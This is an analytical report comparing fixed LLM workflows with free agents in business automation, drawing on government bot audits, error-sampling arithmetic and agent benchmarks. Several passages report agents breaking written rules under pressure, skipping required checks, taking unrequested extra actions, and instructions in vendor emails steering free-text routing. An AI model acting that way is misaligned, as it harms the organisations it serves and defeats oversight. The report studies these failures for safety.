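Upkeep affects safety as well as cost because a constraint protects a process only while it matches that process. Suppose the company in the invoice example begins buying from European vendors. The code compares the number on the invoice with the number on the order but ignores the currency, so an invoice for €5,000 always passes the 2% check against an order for $5,000. At an exchange rate of $1.10 to the euro, the company pays the equivalent of $5,500, which is 10% too much, even though the model has read the invoice correctly and each step has run in the right order.

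HUD's guidelines required that when an employee started a bot, it use that employee's access rights, so that the department could tell who had looked up what. One bot instead logged in to a database under a machine's identity. HUD explained that it had built the bot before the current guidelines existed, and no one had revised the bot by the time of the audit.

Access rights go out of date in the same way. One HUD employee received access to the RPA system to test a bot and still had it more than two years later, although the department had abandoned the project. ExecutiveGov's *Audit Finds Security Issues With GSA Implementation of Robotic Process Automation* reports that GSA had no process for removing bots it had taken out of service. Both organisations could have produced a document showing that their bots had limited rights, but an attacker or a malfunctioning bot could have used any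 access that was still in place.

Preventing this takes fairly ordinary management. Someone has to be responsible for each workflow, be told about changes to purchasing rules as well as software, and confirm from time to time that the checks still test the right thing. HUD's revised January 2022 policy still had no procedure for handling requests to change a bot.

The owner also has to understand the process well enough to see when a check no longer fits, and automation can weaken that understanding. Eulerich and colleagues found that employees who rely on bots may forget how to do the work by hand. A clerk who matched invoices to orders every day would probably notice the first invoice in euros. Five years after the matching is automated, the company may have nobody who has done it recently.

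## Why do failures in fixed workflows go unnoticed?

The company that overpays its European vendors gets no error message, because each step of the workflow ran as written. This is a silent failure, meaning the result is wrong but no error stops the process. If a bot instead stops because it can't find the amount box, somebody gets an alert that morning and the invoices go out a day late.

An unnoticed failure does more damage the longer it lasts. In the earlier example, 40 of the 20,000 invoices each month (0.2%) got past the checks with an error. If someone notices after a week, the company has about ten invoices to correct. After two years it has 960, some from vendors that have since closed.

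### How a wrong result gets through

A bot can read the wrong thing and report success, as the laboratory bot did when it downloaded the wrong frame. *The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation* (Alexiou, 2020) warns that bots that read the screen as an image may miss a decimal point, which would turn an invoice for $1,000.00 into one for $100,000. The purchase-order check would stop that payment but would not catch a misread due date.

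Developers often let a workflow continue after an error so that one bad invoice doesn't hold up the rest. This is sensible if the failed invoice goes to a clerk, but some n8n error settings let the workflow continue with an empty result. If the failed step was meant to look up credit that the vendor owes the company, the payment step then deducts nothing and the company overpays.

A workflow can also fail because some of its inputs never arrive. If an email filter starts moving one vendor's invoices to the junk folder, the workflow still handles every invoice it gets, and its log shows no errors. The software can't distinguish missing invoices from a day when fewer were sent. The company may not discover the problem until the vendor asks to be paid.

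An LLM step can return an answer in the right format with a false value. *The Structured Output Benchmark* notes that invented values are harder to detect in data fields than in ordinary prose, because they look structurally correct.

Outsiders report some of these errors, but mostly the ones that hurt them. A vendor will probably write if it is paid $100 too little, but it may not notice, or may keep quiet, if it is paid $100 too much.

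### How an LLM step hides a failure

When the input doesn't fit a preset rule, the rule usually stops, whereas a model may return a plausible answer.

| What arrives | A rule that looks for a labelled total | An LLM step |
|---|---|---|
| An invoice that calls the total "balance due" | Stops | Usually reads it correctly |
| A scan with the total cut off | Stops | May add up the visible lines and return that sum |
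| A reminder about an invoice already paid | Stops if the layout differs | May treat it as a new invoice |

Suppose a bot's rule cannot read the total on 200 invoices a month. The bot stops on all 200, and clerks deal with them. An LLM step might read 170 correctly, leave 20 blank and guess wrongly on ten. The clerks would benefit from having only 20 invoices to deal with, and a manager who counts only stopped invoices would record a 90% improvement. But ten invoices would now go through with wrong totals without being flagged.

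The purchase-order check will catch some of those ten. It catches implausible guesses most easily, so the errors it misses tend to be ones a person would also find hard to spot.

### The audit of GSA's bots

GSA's 2020 security policy required the monitoring listed below, which should have helped the agency notice when bots went wrong. GSA's Office of Inspector General examined whether staff carried out that monitoring.

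| Requirement | Purpose | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline monitoring | Alert managers if a bot read, wrote or moved more data than authorised | GSA never developed it |
| Weekly log reviews | Let custodians, the staff who run the bots, find logic and processing errors | Custodians never had access to the logs |
| Annual reviews | Decide whether each bot should stay in use | GSA did not complete them |

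Managers told the auditors that many of the policy's requirements were unrealistic. Their concern about the workload was reasonable. Reading the logs of GSA's 119 active bots every week means 6,188 reviews a year, or about 1,550 hours at an assumed 15 minutes each. But according to the auditors, GSA did not comprehensively assess what monitoring it needed. In February 2023, four months into the audit, it published a revised policy that dropped all three requirements.

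The policy also covered system security plans, which describe how a computer system is protected and what connects to it. Each plan had to list the bots that used the system. The auditors chose 20 bots by judgement and read the plans for the 16 systems those bots used. None of the plans met the requirement. Seven did not mention bots, and ten did not list and authorise the accounts that bots log in with. Because the sample was not random, these results do not give a rate for all 21 systems that bots used. When GSA learned of the findings, it turned the requirement into "suggested actions".

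People also kept their access to bots that GSA had retired. The 24 retired bots had 56 custodians, and GSA failed to remove access within 14 days for 55 of those custodians. Seven custodians kept access for almost ten months to a bot that handled sensitive personal information. GSA had not removed access for any of the 13 developers. The programme's director said they had not considered how to retire bots when setting up the programme.

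GSA agreed with all seven auditors' recommendations but disputed parts of the finding. It said its controls made it "technically impossible" for a bot to delete thousands of records by mistake before GSA noticed, and that its policy changes kept the bots secure. It also argued that its rules required staff only to give notice within 14 days. The inspector general reaffirmed the finding and replied that the warning about deleted records was general background, based on a guide from a federal group that GSA had set up. GSA promised to restore the requirement on security plans.

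Four of the seven recommendations were still open on 31 March 2026, according to GSA's *Administrator's Semiannual Management Report to Congress* (2026). The four are to assess GSA's monitoring, enforce its policy and review the security plans. GSA had moved the deadline from July 2025 to August 2026.

The security auditors did not test whether the bots' results were correct. Their report is good evidence that GSA would have had trouble noticing errors, but it does not show how many there were.

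### An audit that measured the errors

Auditors at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) did check results. VA pays a monthly benefit to survivors of people whose deaths resulted from military service. An automated system extracts data from documents such as death certificates and applies preset rules. It can grant a claim, authorise the payment and produce the letter without human involvement. Claims it can't grant go to staff.

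VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) sampled 160 of about 8,100 claims that the system granted between September 2023 and August 2024. Half of the sample involved high blood pressure, because early tests had suggested a higher risk of error in those claims. The auditors weighted the results to represent all the claims.

| Problem | Decisions in the sample | Estimate for all 8,100 |
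|---|---|---|
| The decision does not describe the evidence as required | 160 of 160 | Nearly all |
| The letter omits findings in the claimant's favour | 145 of 160 | About 7,200 |
| The payment is wrong | 9 of 160 | About 420, with a 90% interval of 124 to 713 |

The evidence supported most of the grants, so the common defects were in the explanations. These defects still matter because findings in a claimant's favour generally bind VA in later decisions. The sample contained only nine payment errors, which made the estimate uncertain, so VA OIG reported the low end of at least 2% of decisions and $2.7 million in wrong payments. The central estimates were about 5% and $6.7 million.

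An analyst had reported the missing evidence in April 2020, the month before VA began phasing in the system. The report was closed within the month without action because the responsible office thought that the letter and the decision together met the legal requirement. The office's later quality reviews mainly checked whether the system had extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and reached the right outcome, and did not look for this problem. A system can pass those checks every time even if its rules omit something the law requires.

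VA's benefits administration maintains that the automated decisions comply with the law. It also argues that staff checklists are meant to find human variation, which a rule-based system doesn't have. This is a reasonable argument for checking fewer cases, since reading one letter against the full checklist would reveal a mistake the system makes every time, but it doesn't justify a shorter checklist. An LLM step does vary from case to case, so a workflow that contains one needs both a full checklist and a large sample.

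The audit did not measure errors in claims that staff decided by hand, so it cannot show whether automation made the service worse. Complaints about VA's automation have continued. In *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar*, Hogan (2026) reports that employees blame mistakes that can delay or deny benefits on a tool meant to speed up claims review.

### How many results someone has to check

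If a share *p* of results is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 0.2% wrong, a sample of 100 contains an error only 18% of the time.

| Share of results wrong | Chance that a sample of 100 contains an error | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 59 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 18% | 1,497 |
| 0.05% | 5% | 5,990 |

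At one minute per invoice, 1,497 checks take about 25 hours. A company that checks 100 invoices a month would need 15 months to reach the same 95% chance, and by then about 600 faulty invoices would have gone through. Even if the company finds no errors in 100 invoices, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, or 600 faulty invoices a month.

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error. If the reviewer misses half of them, the sample needed for a 0.2% error rate doubles to about 3,000.

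Very small samples can miss a high error rate. VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) covers a project in which staff used automatically compiled summaries of medical records to decide claims about high blood pressure. The auditors found wrong decisions in 16 of 60 claims, or 27%, mainly because the project's guidance to staff differed from VA's manual. VA's own reviewers had checked the decisions in only three of the project's 183 claims and found no errors. At a 27% error rate, three randomly chosen claims would all be correct 39% of the time. VA OIG closed its recommendation for better quality checks in September 2025.

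### Finding errors with less reading

Reconciliation compares totals from separate records, so it can cover every invoice. If 20,000 invoices arrive and the workflow pays 18,900, sends 900 to clerks and rejects 150, then 50 are missing. The count of arrivals has to come from outside the workflow, such as from the mail server, or it will omit invoices that never reached the workflow. The company can also compare its payments with the statements that vendors send, which would reveal an error such as paying $5,020 on a bill for $4,920. Reconciliation is little help with text, because a false promise in an email doesn't change any total.

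Planted test cases measure how well the other checks work. The company might add 50 invoices with known errors to the normal flow, make sure that none can be paid, and count how many its checks and reviewers catch. If they catch 40, the detection rate is about 80%, though with so few cases it could be from 67% to 89%. If they also find eight genuine errors in the same period, there were probably about ten in total.

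That estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tested an AI reviewer on short financial briefs, planted realistic errors such as another company's figure or two swapped digits. It also recorded which lines of the original accounts the reviewer looked up. A company could keep the same record to tell whether its reviewers looked at the source and missed the error, or never looked.

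Sampling by risk concentrates checks where errors are likely or expensive, such as on new vendors and awkward layouts. Suppose a fifth of the invoices contain 32 of the 40 monthly errors. The error rate in that group is 0.8%, so 373 checks there give a 95% chance of finding an error. A random sample of all invoices would need 1,497 checks for the same chance. VA does something similar with changes to the bank accounts that receive benefits. It says one or two in 1,000 of these changes are fraudulent. According to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), VA uses an AI model to choose which changes investigators should examine.

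This method can miss errors nobody expected. While the company bought only in dollars, it would not have listed currency as a risk. Some of the sample should therefore stay random. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar combination of targeted and ordinary reviews for US food benefits. When the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target error rate, and adding ordinary reviews raised that to 25. When the AI flagged all detectable errors, adding ordinary reviews still raised the number from 21 to 27. These results depend on assumed detection and correction rates.

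### Whether reviewers stay alert

Many organisations depend on people to catch errors that the software misses. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites another finding from Pan and colleagues' survey, that 74% of the deployed systems rely primarily on human evaluation.

People detect a signal less well as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer, according to research summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). At an error rate of 0.2%, a clerk who spends a minute on each invoice encounters an error about once every eight hours. Alexiou, an IT auditor, argues that people tend to agree with bots, especially bots that are rarely wrong, and that checking a bot's work thoroughly means redoing it.

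In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who supervised an AI agent on programming tasks. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it had a defect that passed the available checks, and sometimes it failed visibly. Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they often missed the defects that passed the checks while feeling highly confident. Some misinterpreted evidence of a defect in front of them. In an earlier round of interviews, one user of AI tools said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

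The study was small, and checking code differs from checking invoices. But if people look more closely after they see failures, an LLM step that removes most of the visible failures also gives them less reason to look.

Reviewing more cases doesn't help if the reviewers can't recognise the errors. In VA's blood pressure project, an internal review covered the summaries for 167 of the 183 claims. VA reported 100% accuracy for summaries that the auditors had found deficient. A contractor later found deficiencies in every summary it examined. A project leader told VA OIG that the internal reviewers may not have been the best group for the job, because their expertise was not in automation.

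### What staff forget

The forgetting that Eulerich and colleagues reported also makes errors harder to recognise, and it can stay hidden for years. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied an IT services firm that stopped using software for fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the value of things such as buildings and machines. The loss of skill became apparent only then, and it disrupted daily work.

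In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) describe how people who rely more on automation become less aware of what it is doing, less careful to maintain their own skills and less thorough in checking its output. Workers and managers may both fail to acknowledge the decline. In iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, Rinta-Kahila says that accountants could not do the work without their fixed-asset software, which caused major problems for clients. These accounts all concern the withdrawal of such software and may describe a single firm, so they show that the problem can be serious but not how common it is.

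The company in the invoice example could guard against this by having clerks process 100 random invoices a month by hand, without seeing the model's answers, and using code to compare the results. The clerks would stay in practice and could not just agree with the model, and the company would collect correct answers for testing the next model. At five minutes per invoice, this would take about eight hours a month. If the model made errors on 0.2% of invoices, most monthly samples would contain none of them, so the company would also need reconciliation and checks on its riskiest invoices.

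## Do free agents do better than fixed workflows?

In experiments on routine work, agents have been slower, more expensive and somewhat less reliable than scripts. A company might still consider using an agent to process its invoices, because fixed workflows need so much checking, repair and retesting. When researchers give the same model more or less freedom, fixed steps make its behaviour more predictable. They help weak models most and can slightly reduce the accuracy of strong ones.

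### Scripted bots against agents

Schulz and colleagues, whose bot sometimes picked the wrong frame on a laboratory's web portal, also built an agent for the same job. Both systems had to download only the mammography and breast ultrasound reports for 69 patients. Both systems did this twice, a week apart, with 142 reports to fetch in total.

| Both rounds together | Scripted bot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
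| Correct decisions on whether to download a document | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Reports missed | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong downloads | 5 | 11 |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |
| Change in accuracy between rounds | 0.44 points | 3.51 points |

There were so few errors that part of the accuracy gap could be due to chance, but the gaps in time and cost are too large for chance to explain. At 20,000 reports a month, the bot would cost $600 and the agent $3,740.

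The bot's wrong downloads came from the frame error, which the researchers fixed. They could not explain why the agent missed reports only in the first round. Their paper also lists a 100% rate of complete downloads for both systems, which is hard to reconcile with five missed reports.

The portal's layout did not change during the study, so the study did not test whether the agent could cope with a new one. The agent also ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small and fairly old model. It had little freedom, because ordinary code went through the patients one at a time, supplied the rules for selecting exams and saved the reports, while the model mainly decided where to click and type.

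In *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025) gave their agent more freedom. They compared an Anthropic agent with bots built in UiPath, a commercial RPA product. The agent ran Claude Sonnet 4 and operated a computer through its screen. The tasks came from a website of RPA exercises.

| Task | Bot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Copy staff data into a form whose layout keeps changing | 10 of 10 runs succeeded, 140 seconds | 0 of 1 |
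| Watch a share price and report when it drops below $70 | 10 of 10, 54 seconds | 9 of 10, 110 seconds |
| Record the details of four invoices | 10 of 10, 20 seconds | 6 of 10, 203 seconds |

On the first task, the agent found the moving fields without trouble until its software froze. On the invoices, the agent sometimes opened an office program it didn't need, and those runs usually failed. With only ten runs each, even the gap between six and ten successes is not statistically significant.

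The agent needed much less preparation. Writing a working prompt for the invoices took about 15 minutes, while building the bot took about four hours, including time for the developer to learn text recognition and fix mistakes. These are single measurements, but the difference is large.

Sonnet 4 is now well behind the best models, so the agent's scores are out of date. The bots' perfect scores probably also overstate how well RPA works, because the exercises were short and tidy. *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models* (Wornow, Narayan and colleagues, 2024) describes a company whose invoice-processing bot was only 60% accurate when it went live. The bot took six months to reach 95%, and two full-time employees still had to monitor it.

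### The same model with more or less freedom

The bots in both experiments contained no language model, so the results don't show how an agent compares with a workflow that has an LLM step. A better test keeps the model the same and changes only what decides the order of steps.

*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) compares two ways of using a language model to translate programs into Python from COBOL, an old language that banks and governments still use. In one version, code fixed the order of editing, checking and testing, and the rules for retrying. In the other, the model made those decisions, with the same prompts and tools.

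For all three models tested, translations made in the fixed order passed more of the tests on average, but by half a percentage point or less. The fixed order also did slightly better in its worst runs. But leaving the model in control more often produced a program that passed every test, by 1.6 to 3.4 points. It also cost far more. For one group of programs, each successful translation cost over $140, compared with about $40 for the fixed order.

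If a company uses only programs that pass every test, the free version's higher success rate is an advantage, because a failed run is visible and does no harm. But the differences are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. The translations also passed more tests than the original COBOL programs, which is odd because a translation is supposed to behave exactly like the original.

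*One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 15,475 trials of business procedures such as classifying dangerous goods. In one version, the model received the whole procedure at the start. In the other, a server sent one instruction at a time and waited for the model to report a result before sending the next. The model could still choose how to carry out each step, so the second version lies between an agent and a fixed workflow.

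| Model | Followed the procedure | Followed it and answered correctly | Change in all correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B (small) | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points |

In the last column, the small model's gain could be chance, but the three losses are statistically significant.

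Part of the loss was desirable, because models that received the whole procedure sometimes gave the right answer without doing the required checks. In a procedure for vetting business customers, 31% to 49% of correct answers, depending on the model, came from runs that skipped most or all of those checks. Releasing one step at a time cut that share to between 0% and 8%. A model that approves invoices without looking at the purchase order will usually be right, because most invoices are legitimate, but it will also approve fraudulent ones.

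Other losses were real, because a model that saw only one step at a time could not look ahead when a procedure had many branches. In video classification, the rate of correct answers that followed the procedure fell by an average of 21.6 points.

The test for following a procedure was lenient, since a model passed if it used at least half of the expected tools. When Schabert and Peters required all of them, GLM 5's score fell from 87% to 84% and Kimi K2.5's from 89% to 83%. They argue that their benchmark isn't suited to the stricter test, because it doesn't record which tools each case needs. The benefit for the stronger models is therefore uncertain. The researchers had also corrected some procedures using records from the step-by-step version on the same tasks they later reported results for, which may have favoured that version.

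In Schabert and Peters' test, giving the model one step at a time cost two to three times as much as giving it the whole procedure, whereas the fixed order in Lwin and Kumar's test saved money. The results probably differ because Lwin and Kumar's code ran the steps itself, while Schabert and Peters' model had to request and report each one.

*StructureClaw* (2026) reports a much bigger improvement on structural engineering tasks, where a full workflow raised success from 22.0% to 82.9% across nine models. But the workflow also added guidance and checks. OpenClaw, a different agent system, did about as well with the same engineering capabilities, though it was slower and used more tool calls. So most of the improvement probably came from those capabilities rather than the fixed steps.

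### Following company policy

Researchers use customer service to test whether agents both finish tasks and obey rules. Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents, launched the best-known benchmark, τ-bench, in June 2024. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes records, and must follow a written policy. For example, it fails if it grants a refund that the policy forbids.

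In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) turned each policy in a later version of the benchmark into a flowchart. A second model compared the conversation with the flowchart and gave the agent the next step. With GPT 5.4 in both roles, the share of tasks the agent completed in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62%, averaged over airline, retail and telecom tasks. In telecom, where the order of steps matters most, it rose from 19% to 61%.

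The share of telecom runs that reached the right result by the right procedure rose from 17.5% without the guide to 56.2% with it. On a set of airline tasks, customers who lied to get forbidden changes succeeded in 20.0% of attempts against the unguided agent and 8.7% against the guided one.

Giving the flowchart directly to the agent, without the second model, worked much worse. On a smaller set of retail tasks, the share completed successfully in all four attempts fell from 57.5% to 35%. An agent with written procedures may need something outside it to track which step it is on. *Beyond IVR* (2026) likewise found that an agent whose prompts followed the workflow's structure was more reliable than one with a single unchanging prompt.

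The guide is a model that mostly gives advice, so it is not a fixed workflow. It blocks the first unauthorised change to a record after each customer message, but an agent that ignores the advice and immediately tries again can make the change.

The unguided agent also did surprisingly badly. It passed 38.4% of telecom tasks on an average attempt, while LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a page that collects benchmark scores, lists GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. The set-ups probably differ, and the guide may have made up for a weakness that a better agent would not have had. Claude Sonnet 4.6 started higher on the airline tasks and gained less, going from 72% to 78% over four attempts.

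Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* reports that frontier models now routinely pass more than 80% of the older τ-bench tasks on the first try. It also introduces a harder test, set in a bank with 698 internal documents, where the average task needs information from about 19 of them. The best score on this test was 25.5% in March 2026 and later rose to 37.4%. Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* now puts the leading model, Qwen3.8 Max, at 51.3%.

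Many agents failed this test by carrying out the right action and then adding another that the customer had not asked for, such as disputing a charge as fraud when ordering a replacement card. A workflow with no route to the extra action could not make that mistake. But all these scores come from agents, and it would be hard to write a route for every combination of 698 documents.

### Breaking a rule to finish the job

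An agent may know a rule and still break it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 openly available models office tasks they could complete only by breaking a rule. In one task, a payment needed two signatures but had only one. The right response was to do the permitted part and report the rest.

When a rule was in an internal document, the agents broke it in 32.2% of runs. This rose to 43.6% when the researchers added pressure by telling them to finish the task and using software to send them back to work each time they stopped. When the user stated the same rule in the request, the agents broke it in 4.7% of runs without the added pressure and 8.5% with it. In the runs with added pressure, 98.3% of violations of document rules came after the agent had encountered the rule. Agents often used an emergency option meant for other situations.

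Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the document rules and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%, so the choice of model can matter more than the added pressure. Because every task contained a conflict by design, these rates don't show how often agents break rules in ordinary work.

Lee and colleagues did not test a fixed workflow. A workflow that checked for both signatures would not have sent the payment, whatever the model answered. But a company could protect an agent in the same way by building the check into the payment software and removing the emergency option. The protection here comes from enforcing the rule in code, so the agent can still choose the order of the other steps.

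### Which measurements bear on safety

Many of these experiments measure whether automation is worth buying, and only some measure whether it does harm.

| Measurement | What it bears on |
|---|---|
| Running time, cost and preparation | Productivity |
| Tasks completed or tests passed | Mostly productivity, unless failures go unnoticed |
| Missed reports and wrong downloads | Safety, if someone's care or privacy depends on them |
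| Variation between runs | Both, because past tests predict an erratic system poorly |
| Correct answers without the required checks | Safety |
| Rules broken and lies that succeeded | Safety |

By this standard, the evidence that structure makes a model safer comes mainly from Schabert and Peters and from Kang and colleagues, but neither group tested a workflow run entirely by code. Lwin and Kumar tested one, but they measured the quality and cost of translations. None of these experiments compared how many harmful actions the same model took as an agent and inside a fully fixed workflow.

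### Will better models make fixed steps unnecessary?

On one view, structure helps weak models but hinders them as they improve. In 2024, Wornow and colleagues found that giving GPT-4 a written procedure raised its completion rate on 30 web tasks from 17% to 40%. Models now need much less help. In Schabert and Peters' test, fixed steps helped the smallest model, but the stronger ones gave fewer correct answers with them. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) argues that strong models with direct access to business software may need no elaborate agent system around them. However, the paper compares these simpler agents with other agents, not with fixed workflows.

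The opposing view is that a more capable model cannot replace the predictability of a fixed structure. *LLM-as-Code* treats skipped steps as a structural weakness and points out that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but its chance of finishing a task without any still falls as the task gets longer. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) adds that when the steps are stable and known in advance, fixed stages are easier to debug and make costs easier to control.

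How much this matters depends on the error rate. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions about what to do next on each of the company's 20,000 monthly invoices. If each decision is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, about 199 invoices a month go wrong. At 99.999%, about two go wrong, far fewer than the 40 misread invoices that get past the checks in the fixed workflow. Accidental missteps would then no longer be a strong reason to fix the order of the steps.

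The company would still have to show that the agent was that good. To be 95% confident that fewer than one decision in 100,000 is wrong, it would have to check about 300,000 decisions and find no errors. That is six weeks of the company's invoices, and a new model would need a new test. The result would also be weak evidence of how the agent would handle an attacker who keeps trying until one email works. In the fixed workflow, a reviewer can confirm from the code that the purchase-order check always comes before payment.

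The first view is therefore largely right about accuracy, and the second about guarantees. For a stable job like paying invoices, fixing the order of steps reduces accuracy only slightly and probably saves money, so better models are a weak reason to stop doing so. For procedures with many branches, where a model needs to look ahead, fixed steps can already make the results worse.

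## Why do organisations loosen the constraints, and when do they tighten them?

Suppose the invoice workflow has 70% coverage, meaning it completes 14,000 of the 20,000 monthly invoices without a person. The other 6,000 go to clerks. At ten minutes each, that is 1,000 hours a month, or the work of about six full-time employees. Many of these invoices are valid, but the workflow has no rule for them because they come with a credit note, cover half an order or come from a new vendor.

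The company can write more rules, but it will start with the most common cases. Suppose the first new rule covers 1,500 invoices a month and each later rule covers half as many as the one before.

| New rule | Invoices covered per month | Clerk hours saved per month | Coverage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,500 | 250 | 77.5% |
| 2nd | 750 | 125 | 81.3% |
| 4th | 188 | 31 | 84.1% |
| 8th | 12 | 2 | 84.9% |

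If each rule takes four hours a month to test and maintain, the eighth takes more time than it saves. On these assumptions, coverage never passes 85%, however many rules the company writes, and about 3,000 invoices a month still go to clerks. Real exceptions won't halve so neatly, but the ones left tend to be rare and unlike each other.

Giving the model more discretion looks cheaper than writing a rule for each case. If the model could settle 80% of the last 3,000 invoices, it would save 400 hours a month, worth $16,000 at $40 an hour. The company can calculate that saving in advance, but it can only guess at the cost of errors. If the model got 5% of those 2,400 invoices wrong, it would make 120 errors a month, and an average cost above $133 per error would wipe out the saving. The break-even point is somewhat higher because clerks make mistakes too, but one fraudulent payment of $50,000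 would cancel about three months of savings.

### What each loosening gives up

The company would probably loosen the workflow one change at a time, each for a sensible reason.

| Change | Invoices it helps with | Guarantee lost |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes free-text instructions for the next step instead of choosing one of three routes | Credit notes, part deliveries, disputes | A reviewer can list everything the workflow might do |
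| The model can set up new vendors | First invoices from new suppliers | Money goes only to businesses that a person has approved |
| The model can change bank details | Vendors that have switched banks | An email cannot redirect a payment |
| No clerk approves these changes | All of the above | A person sees each change before money moves |

With free-text routing, instructions hidden in a vendor's email can end up in the text that the next step carries out, rather than only influencing the choice among three routes. The money still goes only to accounts on file, which limits the damage.

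Changing bank details removes that limit. A thief who forges an email from a real vendor needs no prompt injection. The payment can go to the thief even when the invoice is genuine, the amount is correct and the purchase order matches.

The changes are also more dangerous together than separately. If the model can set up vendors but a clerk approves each one, someone posing as a supplier still has to fool the clerk. Without the clerk, the purchase order is the only remaining record that an outsider can't write, and it protects the company only if free-text instructions can't make the workflow skip checking it.

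The company could get most of the benefit from the third change at much lower risk. The model could propose new bank details, and the code could hold the payment until a clerk had called the vendor on a number already on file. With 50 updates to bank details a month and ten minutes per call, this would take about eight hours a month.

### From rule-based bots to agents

The RPA industry faced the same coverage problem earlier, because its bots could do only work that people had reduced to rules. According to *ProAgent* (Ye, Cong and colleagues, 2023), the industry tried to get past this limit with "intelligent process automation" and "cognitive automation", which added machine learning to particular parts of a process, such as converting data between formats. The paper proposes "agentic process automation", in which LLM agents build the workflow and make the decisions that rules can't express.

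The ProAgent system used GPT-4 to turn a manager's request into a Python program that ran on n8n. The program could call a model as a "DataAgent" to carry out a task such as writing a report, or as a "ControlAgent" to choose among listed branches. In the demonstration, the workflow read a spreadsheet of business lines and decided whether each one served consumers or companies. It posted the profits of the consumer lines to Slack and emailed a report on each line that served companies to that line's manager.

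The ControlAgent has about as much freedom as the invoice model does when it picks a route. The larger loosening is that a model also wrote the list of routes, whereas people write and review that list in the invoice workflow.

The evidence for ProAgent was one demonstration with two example runs. One run may contain an error, because its email to a manager called customer feedback "overwhelmingly positive" although the product description printed in the paper mentions no feedback. Ye and colleagues themselves warned that people might extend their trust in stable, rule-based workflows to agents that don't deserve it.

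The products have clearly changed since then, and Weber found that established RPA platforms now offer ready-made LLM blocks. It is less clear whether customers benefit from giving the model more control. In an independent test by Průcha and colleagues, UiPath bots were faster and more reliable than an agent. Tests like this don't support the idea that agents are simply the next stage of RPA.

### The argument that tools turn into agents

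In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which finds a good route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that agents will outcompete such "tool AIs" for two reasons.

One reason to loosen the constraints is economic. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster. If *h* is one half, the process can at most double in speed. If a clerk spent one minute approving each invoice, that would take 333 hours a month, and no improvement in the model would reduce it. As the model gets faster and cheaper, the clerk accounts for more of the remaining cost. Eventually the person may make the results worse. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess",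 where people play with computer help and where, by about 2007, the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games.

Gwern's other reason is that agents should be better at working out answers, because they can choose what information to examine and how long to spend on it. An agent can always choose not to act, so with enough experience it should at least match a tool. For example, a model that could look up a vendor's earlier bills would probably read a smudged total better than one that sees a single page. A company that wants accuracy may therefore widen a model's access, even if it has no interest in autonomy.

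*Tools want to become agents* adds that if someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal, the best plan may be to put the AI in charge. A company that asked a model how to save its clerks' 1,000 hours might well get that advice, and following it might save the hours.

One reply is that there are many options between giving advice and full autonomy. Trading algorithms act without a person approving each trade, but under tight limits on what they may do. In the similarly constrained invoice workflow, no person approves invoices on the "pay" route, so the argument about human delay applies only to the 6,000 exceptions.

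Another reply is that most of the intelligence comes from large models trained to make predictions, and a fixed workflow can use the same models that an agent uses. Those who agree with Gwern can answer that developers soon connected those models to tools because doing so was easy and useful. But a company can buy a better model without giving it more tools.

The claim that an agent can always match a tool also leaves out the work of checking that it does. Gwern expects people to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse", but agents may still be considerably worse at some routine work, such as the report downloads that Schulz and colleagues tested. Gwern also accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the shift to agents. The essay is therefore more convincing as an account of the pressure to loosen constraints than as a forecast that every workflow will loosen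 them.

### People who approve without looking

Constraints can also loosen without a management decision, if the people who must approve a model's work stop reading it. The best data on this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which until recently asked users by default to approve each action.

In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that the use of automatic approval rose from about 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40% among those with at least 750. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in. Anthropic notes that some may just have been changing a default setting to suit their preferences. Users who distrusted the agent were also less likely to stay for 750 sessions.

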